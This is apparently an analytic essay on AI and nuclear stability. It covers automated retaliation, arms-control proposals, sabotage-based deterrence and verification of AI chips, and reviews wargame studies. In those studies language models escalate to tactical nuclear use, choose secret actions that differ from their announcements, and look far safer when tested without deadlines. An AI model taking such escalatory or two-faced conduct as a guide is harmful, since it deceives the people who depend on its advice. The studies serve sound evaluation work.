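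The journal version of the study appeared as *Delegating Destruction* (2026). In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz say the study showed that automation made the threats more credible. This is true of the public, but among MPs nearly all of the increase in credibility came from the explicit wording of the threat. Since politicians are closer to the decision, the coercive benefit of automation looks small.

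It might be smaller still in practice. The participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. A real government would have to prove this to its enemies, who would suspect a hidden off switch. The experiments measured only how the target might react, so they cannot show whether any leader would accept the risk of building such a system.

### Language models in simulated crises

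*AI Arms and Influence* (Kenneth Payne, 2026) reports another set of experiments, in which language models rather than people played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The choices ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming more severe, and only the side that took it would know the escalation was accidental.

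At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war was much rarer than tactical use. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule escalated an already extreme choice.

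The result most relevant to a fast conventional defeat is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons far more often in games with a deadline. In open-ended games, it used them 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent of its games. As the threshold model predicts, the prospect of losing soon made nuclear use more likely, because restraint no longer offered a way to avoid the loss. A developer who tested the model only without deadlines would have thought it much safer than it was.

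Some of this violence occurred because the game's rules rewarded escalation. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to how much further it went, and a side with a large enough lead won the game. Using nuclear weapons against conventional forces gave a player an extra advantage. A player could therefore win through actions that would ruin a real country. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios are artificial and that 21 games are too few to establish every finding firmly.

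A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), had different results. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, in thousands of variations, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, but threatened it in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

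Both studies included GPT-5.2, so the setting must account for much of the difference. In the benchmark, the model makes a single choice, with no opponent to respond and no score to win. We can't infer from either number how often AI in general would recommend nuclear war, because the answer depends so heavily on the question.

A model's advice in a crisis also depends partly on chance. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same crisis question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the prompts. For 24 per cent, the model chose a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. The models also chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, but an American analyst who used a model to predict North Korean behaviour could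 mistake the model's tendencies for intelligence about Pyongyang.

Such simulations can expose faults in a model, such as sensitivity to deadlines or inconsistent advice, before a government relies on it. They are much weaker evidence of how governments would behave, because a model has no country at risk and, Payne suggests, may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. His finding that the models showed little nuclear taboo does not mean that the taboo no longer restrains leaders.

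The benchmark has no human answers for comparison. In an earlier study that included them, Max Lamparth and colleagues found the models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. To learn whether such advice is dangerous, researchers would have to give it to some officials during an exercise and compare their decisions with those of officials who didn't receive it.

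## What a new framework for strategic stability would need to cover

American and Soviet negotiators designed Cold War arms control for two countries that mainly feared each other's nuclear missiles. The last surviving treaty of this kind was New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed each to carry out 18 inspections a year at the other's bases. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

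Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to New START's limits while Russia and the United States worked out a successor. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned him down, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months ended in August, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two countries had no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making more proposals.

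Reviving New START would help, but it would leave out much of what now threatens stability. The treaty never limited China, which has more than doubled its arsenal since 2019. It also didn't limit missile defences or most conventional missiles. It could not bind Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons but in June 2025 destroyed at least seven Russian bombers of a type the treaty counted.

A new framework would have to preserve each state's ability to retaliate, restrain attacks on nuclear forces, and keep people in control of nuclear use. It would also have to cover missile defences and long-range conventional weapons, include more countries, and address the possibility of one state pulling far ahead in AI. States can do some of this on their own, which matters because they are reaching very few agreements.

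### Keeping retaliation survivable

Gottemoeller offers the most practical proposal. She wants nuclear-armed states to strengthen the sites where they keep their weapons, make more of those weapons mobile, and surround bases with defences that can react within minutes to drones launched from nearby. These defences would have to be cheap and plentiful, like the ones Ukraine builds. None of this would threaten a rival, since building a shelter over a bomber, for example, does not improve a state's ability to strike first.

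States that trust their forces to survive an attack can wait before retaliating. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) urges the major powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. It makes sense for states to protect their weapons before making these changes, because a state with exposed silos still has a reason to want the option of launching on warning.

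The main obstacle is that governments want their own retaliatory forces to survive an attack, but not always their rivals'. In the National Institute for Public Policy's *Journal of Policy & Strategy* (2026), Madelyn Creedon, Eric Edelman and three other veterans of American nuclear policy argue that the United States must threaten what enemy leaders value most, including the survival of the regime, the secret police, the arms industry and nuclear forces. But the United States can't deter China by aiming at its nuclear forces and also reassure China that those forces are safe. It could threaten only the other things on that list, but it would then give up damage limitation.

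By late 2026 each nuclear-armed state was protecting its forces in its own way, some by adding warheads. Perry World House describes them as investing in deterrence rather than cooperation. Creedon and her co-authors recommend that the United States quickly move warheads from its reserve onto missiles it already deploys. This would add warheads but do little to help them survive an attack, because an attacker would have the same targets to hit.

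### Restraining attacks on nuclear forces and sites

Gottemoeller also proposes that states pledge not to attack one another's nuclear power plants and military nuclear facilities, even with conventional weapons. The nuclear-armed states would make the pledge first, and all others could join later. She wants the taboo against using nuclear weapons to extend to conventional attacks on nuclear targets.

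Her model is an agreement that India and Pakistan signed in 1988. Each New Year's Day they exchange lists of nuclear facilities that they promise not to attack, and they have kept this up through several crises. The agreement covers reactors, enrichment plants and stores of nuclear material, but not air bases or missile units, so India didn't break it in May 2025 when it struck Pakistani bases that have nuclear missions. Extending the pledge to such bases would be a much bigger step than copying the 1988 agreement.

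One difficulty is that an enemy can use a list to find what is on it. Nobody would list the positions of mobile launchers, whose safety depends on concealment. A military list would probably have to include only sites already visible by satellite, such as silos, submarine ports, warning radars and large command bunkers.

A pledge not to attack nuclear forces would also have to address sites that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Russia launches conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities from bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and Ukraine would be foolish to promise not to attack those bombers. The pledge could borrow a rule from humanitarian law, under which a hospital loses its protection if soldiers fire from it. A base would be off limits only while its owner kept it out of conventional fighting. This would give states a reason to reduce entanglement by separating their nuclear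 and conventional forces.

A pledge would also change what an attack means. In the earlier radar example, losing the radar raised Red's estimate of a disarming attack from 2 to 16 per cent, on the assumption that Blue had a 10 per cent chance of hitting it in an ordinary air campaign. Suppose a pledge made Blue so careful that this chance fell to 1 per cent. If Blue hit the radar anyway, Red's estimate would become

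(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01)

or about 65 per cent. Red would lose its radar in far fewer wars, but a pilot's mistake or a bad entry in a target database would be four times as alarming. The pledge is still probably worth having. It would need a fast way for Blue to admit an error, and for Red to have some reason to believe it.

No group of nuclear-armed states has adopted the proposal, and recent practice contradicts it. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps asking governments not to attack nuclear plants in wartime, but armies have targeted them in Ukraine and the Middle East. The United States and Israel have repeatedly bombed Iran's nuclear sites and would surely want an exception for suspected weapons programmes. An exception that broad would also let other countries decide for themselves which programmes to suspect.

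### Keeping people in control of nuclear use

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", the first time the American and Chinese leaders had done so together. An American commission on AI had suggested something similar in 2021, and Britain, France and the United States had made a joint commitment in 2022.

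The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the statements governments have made since, which sound similar but differ in what they cover.

| State | Statement | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Report of May 2026, repeating earlier policy | Both informing and carrying out the president's decisions |
| Britain and France | Joint paper with the United States, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions |
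| China | Statement with Biden, 2024; white paper, 2025 | The decision to use nuclear weapons; "ultimate responsibility" |
| Russia | Report of 2026 | Unspecified, but human judgement plays "a decisive role" |
| India | Speech of February 2026 | Decisions about nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution | Decisions to use nuclear weapons |

Israel and North Korea are missing from the collection.

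"Informing" is the most important word in the American, British and French commitment, because it extends human control beyond the final decision to the actions that inform it. If people had to control only the final decision, a government could let software run its whole warning system and still keep its promise. An error like the double counting in the radar case could then reach the leader unnoticed. The commitment doesn't spell out, though, which actions are "critical" or what control over them would involve.

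*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that states work function by function and identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising. For early warning, a rule might require that officers see the original sensor readings as well as the software's conclusion, and that two independent kinds of sensor agree. The Arms Control Association wants the major powers to go further by making a formal, preferably binding commitment and adding automated "firebreaks" to command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear use.

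Governments disagree about the vocabulary. Russia has opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that the phrase has no clear legal definition. This may be an excuse, but the phrase does lack one. States may also fear that slower procedures with more human involvement would put them at a disadvantage against a rival that automates.

In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to apply the principle. After meeting Xi in November, Trump said they agreed that AI guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). At a UN conference on 4 December, 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted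 the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result partly to Russian opposition. Countries should find it easier to agree on a rule for nuclear launches than on one for battlefield drones, which armies use every day.

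### Limiting missile defences, tracking systems and conventional missiles

Treaties have limited non-nuclear weapons before. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, as amended in 1974, allowed the United States and the Soviet Union 100 interceptors each. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned both nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States left the first in 2002, and the second collapsed in 2019.

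A new limit on missile interceptors could be based on how many warheads a rival needs to get through. Suppose China expects 40 warheads to survive an American first strike and wants about ten of them to reach their targets. If each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of stopping a warhead, China could tolerate about 72 American interceptors. The United States could then fire two at each of 32 warheads and one at each of the other eight, and on average about ten warheads would get through.

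If better software raised an interceptor's chance of hitting to 80 per cent, the same 72 would let only about three warheads through. Inspectors counting interceptors would still find the United States in compliance, but China would have lost most of the ability to retaliate that the ceiling was meant to protect. A treaty would therefore need regular reviews of the ceiling, or limits on things that software can't easily improve, such as how many interceptors can reach a missile in time.

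Tracking systems are harder to limit because states also use them for ordinary purposes. Satellites that could follow a mobile missile launcher, for example, also monitor armies and crops. Strategists have long proposed sanctuaries, areas of ocean where navies would agree not to hunt missile submarines. States could verify this more easily than a promise not to analyse satellite images, because hunting submarines usually requires ships, aircraft or sensors in the water. But a sanctuary also narrows the area an enemy would have to search if it cheated.

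Limits on the range and location of conventional missiles would do more for stability than limits on their accuracy. A ban on basing long-range missiles within reach of another country's silos would be a crude rule, but satellites could help enforce it. If governments can't accept limits, they could still publish how many missiles they plan to have and give notice of tests. Disclosure would at least keep rivals from preparing for a larger threat than the real one, though large plans would frighten them.

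The United States is the main obstacle to limiting defences, but it can argue that they reassure allies such as Japan, even if they alarm China. Creedon and her co-authors report that many allies doubt America would risk a war for them unless it could protect its own territory. Limits on conventional missiles face more widespread obstacles, since the major powers and several of their allies are acquiring more of them.

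None of this is under negotiation. Trump announced Golden Dome in January 2025, and no ceiling applies to it.

### Including several nuclear powers and their allies

Equal limits worked for two countries, but they fail as soon as one wants to match two others. Let U, R and C be the American, Russian and Chinese arsenals. Suppose the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China together, and Russia wants as many as the United States. Then

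U = R + C and R = U

which is possible only if C is zero. At least one of the three would therefore have to accept being outnumbered.

States could accept unequal forces if their goal were to survive an attack and retaliate, rather than to match their rivals. Creedon and her co-authors want a larger American force but say it needn't equal the Russian and Chinese forces combined. With that goal, states would disagree about how many warheads each needs for its targets, which is hard to negotiate but has a solution.

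The Arms Control Association proposes that China, Russia, the United States, Britain and France freeze the size of their nuclear forces, especially long-range missiles and bombers, and add no more warheads to those they already have. Washington and Moscow would meanwhile negotiate a successor to New START. A freeze would be simple, but China would be left with an arsenal about a sixth the size of the American one. China has always refused three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is so much smaller.

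A framework might work better if countries made different commitments. For example, China could limit the number of silos it fills in return for an American limit on interceptors. China would value this trade most if Zhang is right about the reasons for its build-up.

Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons are another complication. Russia has about 2,000 for use in and around Europe, and Creedon and her co-authors write that it reportedly outnumbers the United States ten to one in such weapons. They argue that Russia won't discuss these seriously until the United States deploys more of its own. This has some precedent, since the Soviet Union agreed to the 1987 treaty only after American missiles had arrived in Europe. But those deployments also added to Soviet fears during the war scare of 1983.

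Trump, Xi and Putin met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first time the leaders of all three countries had sat down together. Nuclear weapons were on the agenda. In their declaration, they repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, without a timetable. Putin said afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. The five recognised nuclear powers had already agreed on the same sentence in 2022, along with a stronger one about disarmament, and they have had a regular dialogue for more than 15 years.

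The leaders of the United States, Russia and China could have done more without changing their arsenals. The United States and Russia have had an agreement since 1988 to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, and Russia and China have a similar agreement. Combining the two would have required very little from the three countries.

Allies also have to be part of any agreement, because they own or host many of the weapons concerned. A Russian promise to spare American bases would do little to reassure Poland, and an American limit on conventional missiles would not cover South Korea's. Countries outside nuclear alliances matter as well. Almost 150 states took part in the December conference on the treaty banning nuclear weapons, but the broader conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had ended in May without agreement.

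### Managing a large lead in AI

A state that falls far behind in AI can try to catch up through research, purchase or theft. It can protect or enlarge its nuclear force so that the lead matters less. It can bargain for limits, or accept the leader's dominance in exchange for good treatment. It can also attack, either by sabotage to slow the leader down or by starting a war it would rather fight now than later. The automatic launch systems that Goldstein and Salib describe are a desperate way to protect the nuclear force.

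*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, sets out a theory of deterrence by sabotage called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would spy on the project, then use covert cyberattacks to disrupt the training of its models. If that failed, they might attack power plants or data centres. The paper argues that this roughly describes the existing situation, because large data centres are hard to defend. It recommends that states make the steps of escalation clear, build data centres away from cities, and be more open about their projects, so that nobody attacks by mistake.

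Whether the threat is believable depends on a few quantities. Suppose a lagging state thinks there is a chance p that the leader's project will let it dominate everyone else, which would cost the laggard L. Sabotage would stop the project with probability q, at a cost K that includes any retaliation. The laggard gains by attacking if

p × q × L > K

Suppose the laggard would lose 100 if the leader came to dominate it, an attack on the leader's computing would have a 50 per cent chance of preventing that, and attacking would itself bring a loss of 10. The laggard would then attack if it thought the chance of being dominated was above 20 per cent. If the leader spread its computing over many protected sites and cut the attack's chance of success to 10 per cent, the laggard would have no reason to attack unless it was certain of being dominated. The same would be true if the chance of success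 stayed at 50 per cent but the loss from attacking rose to 50, perhaps because bombing a data centre could start a war between nuclear powers.

Critics have concentrated on p. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that this kind of deterrence has an observability problem. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the decisive advance might be a better algorithm that runs on computers the leader already has. The laggard could miss such an advance, or could mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance and attack needlessly.

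The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also misleading. A state that retaliates after a nuclear strike knows that the strike has happened, whereas under MAIM a lagging state has to attack based on a forecast of harm. The attack will probably become less likely to succeed as the leader uses its AI to improve its defences, so the lagging state has a reason to attack early. Sabotage may also only delay the leader. If the leader was a year ahead and an attack sets it back six months, the lagging state has to attack again or use those months to get something better than a delay.

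MAIM still seems right that a state doesn't have to wait passively while a rival overtakes it. Knowing this, the leading state might find an agreement more attractive. But the threat of sabotage looks like an unreliable way to keep the peace, and a government that believed in it too firmly could start the war it was meant to prevent.

The state leading in AI may refuse limits because it would give up more than any other state, may expect its lead to keep it safe, and may doubt that others will comply. Domestic competition also discourages restraint. The Hoover Institution describes one barely controlled race among a handful of companies and another between two superpowers. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the leading laboratories can now change global security faster than states can write rules. Any agreement would therefore have to bind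 companies whose commercial rivals are mostly in the same country.

The laggard has its own reason for distrust, because the leader may honestly promise not to exploit its advantage, but nothing would hold it to that promise once the advantage had grown. This is a strong argument for concentrating on nuclear forces. If the leader limits its interceptors and the missiles that can reach its rival's silos, the laggard keeps a deterrent that doesn't depend on the leader's goodwill. It might then tolerate a large lead in AI that it would otherwise see as a threat to its survival.

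It is unclear how much time there is to develop a new framework. Technologists warned in July 2026 that they might be close to automating AI research, and Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) examines whether the greatest danger lies in the ambiguous period before very powerful AI or in the race itself. Perry World House has since argued that the speed at which armed forces absorb AI matters more than the speed of AI research. If so, there is probably more time to prepare for new submarines and satellites than for new software, which armed forces can adopt faster.

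### What states could verify

New START relied on counting large objects, such as silos, which take years to dig, and missile submarines, which are about 170 metres long. Even large weapons can be hard to count, because hiding them protects them from attack but also prevents inspection. START I, signed in 1991, addressed this for mobile missiles by letting each side ask the other to open its garage roofs, so that satellites could count the launchers before they went back into hiding.

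AI offers far less to count.

| What a treaty might limit | How others could check | What they would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Silos, submarines, bombers | Satellites and inspections | How many warheads are in storage |
| Interceptors and conventional missiles | Counts at bases, inspectors at factory gates | Better guidance software |
| Data centres and chips | Heat, power use, sales records, inspections | What the chips are computing |
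| Abilities of an AI model | Joint tests | Copies, later changes and hidden skills |
| Human control of launches | Briefings, observed exercises | What crews would do in a war |

A model fits on a few hard drives, and a state could show inspectors a harmless version while keeping another. Retraining can also give a tested model new abilities within days. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) examines the features of AI that make arms control difficult and looks for early steps governments could take to improve the chances of later agreements.

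Hardware offers the best prospect of a real check, because advanced chips are expensive and come from very few factories. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that such chips keep occasional snapshots of any model they are training. A developer would give inspectors a record of the training, and the inspectors would repeat parts of it to see whether it produced the same snapshots. They wouldn't have to examine every chip. If a secret project used 1 per cent of a country's registered chips, and inspectors chose 300 at random, their chance of picking at least one that the project had used would be

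1 − 0.99^300

or about 95 per cent.

The figure applies only to registered chips. A country that kept some off the register, or made its own, could train on those and never appear in the sample. The chips would also have to resist tampering by a government with plenty of time and a laboratory. A limit based on computing power becomes less effective as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a project that needed 27,000 chips today would need 1,000 in three years, which would be much easier to hide. Hardware checks could probably confirm that nobody was openly running a gigantic project, but they couldn't rule out that someone had written a better program for finding mobile launchers, which may not take much computing.

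Agreements about behaviour avoid this problem. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to stop their ships and aircraft from harassing each other at sea, with annual meetings to review complaints, and neither had to reveal how its ships worked. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested in 2021 that states make a similar agreement about incidents with autonomous systems. It could set rules for how a drone should behave near a foreign submarine base, how its owner would signal a malfunction, and whom to call about an incident.

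Xiong (2026) reports in *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* that Xi, speaking in Shenzhen, called for mechanisms for crisis communication and prevention, so an agreement on incidents might be possible. Such mechanisms help only if people use them. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

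Countries can conduct fail-safe reviews without an international agreement. These are independent, periodic examinations of how a country's nuclear systems might fail through accident, misunderstanding or unauthorised use. The United States carried one out in the early 1990s. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for new ones in every nuclear-armed state, because older reviews were based on the assumption that systems mostly behave as designed and can be tested adequately. It also notes that nuclear operators often don't understand advanced AI, while its developers don't understand nuclear operations.

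A review could trace each piece of evidence through the warning system and find errors such as double counting. The results would be secret, which limits its value as arms control, because a rival would learn that the review had happened but not whether anyone had fixed the faults. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) recommends that states limit themselves because agreements on AI are hard to verify. This is sensible, since a state that removes a dangerous program from its own warning system is safer even if no other state does the same.

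### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that AI arms control would damage American security. They object that it treats AI as a class of weapons, when AI is a general-purpose capability that depends on chips, factories, energy and talent. Governments can cap missiles because a missile does one kind of thing, they say, but a cap on AI would reach into the entire economy.

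Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to cheat. They argue that American companies would more or less obey a treaty because courts and agencies would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its own people did not comply. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and with Soviet conduct in nuclear arms control. They add that China is behind in the most advanced models and in the hardware to run them, so it gains whenever everyone else slows down.

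Their evidence of bad faith is a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding tool against about 30 targets, with the AI doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. About four of the intrusions succeeded. Less than four months before the disclosure, China's premier had proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation.

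Much of this is persuasive as an argument against a general cap on AI. The verification problem alone would make such a cap risky, because a government that signed one would have to trust its rival on the points it couldn't check. But the Soviet record is more mixed than the argument implies. The Soviet Union did break the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk. American satellites found the radar in 1983, years before it was ready to use, and Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and later tore the radar down. The United States could detect the violation that early because the treaty limited something big.

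Their argument applies much less to narrow agreements about how states use AI in nuclear forces. Suppose a state gains b if both sides comply with a rule and loses c if it complies while the other cheats. It should accept the rule if the chance that the other side complies is greater than

c / (b + c)

For a broad limit on military AI, b might be 20 and c 60, so a state would want to be 75 per cent sure that its rival would comply. For a rule that people must approve any nuclear launch, b might again be 20, but c might be only 1, because a careful state loses little by keeping its officers in place. A 5 per cent chance of compliance would be enough. Perry World House also argues for such agreements on the ground that the standards and tests for commercial AI are already partly public, so governments could refer to them without exposing secret programmes.

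Dodge and Hochberg's account of the competition can also support an agreement. They write that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained its model on the outputs of Western ones and then gave it away. If China can follow that closely at so little cost, an unrestrained race won't give the United States a lasting lead either. And if China gains more from an agreement than the United States, Washington can ask for something in return, such as a limit on Chinese silos.

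The gap between the United States and China in AI may be the hardest obstacle to a new framework. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers and neither expected to pull ahead again. The United States still thinks it can win in AI, and China has little reason to accept rules that would keep it in second place.
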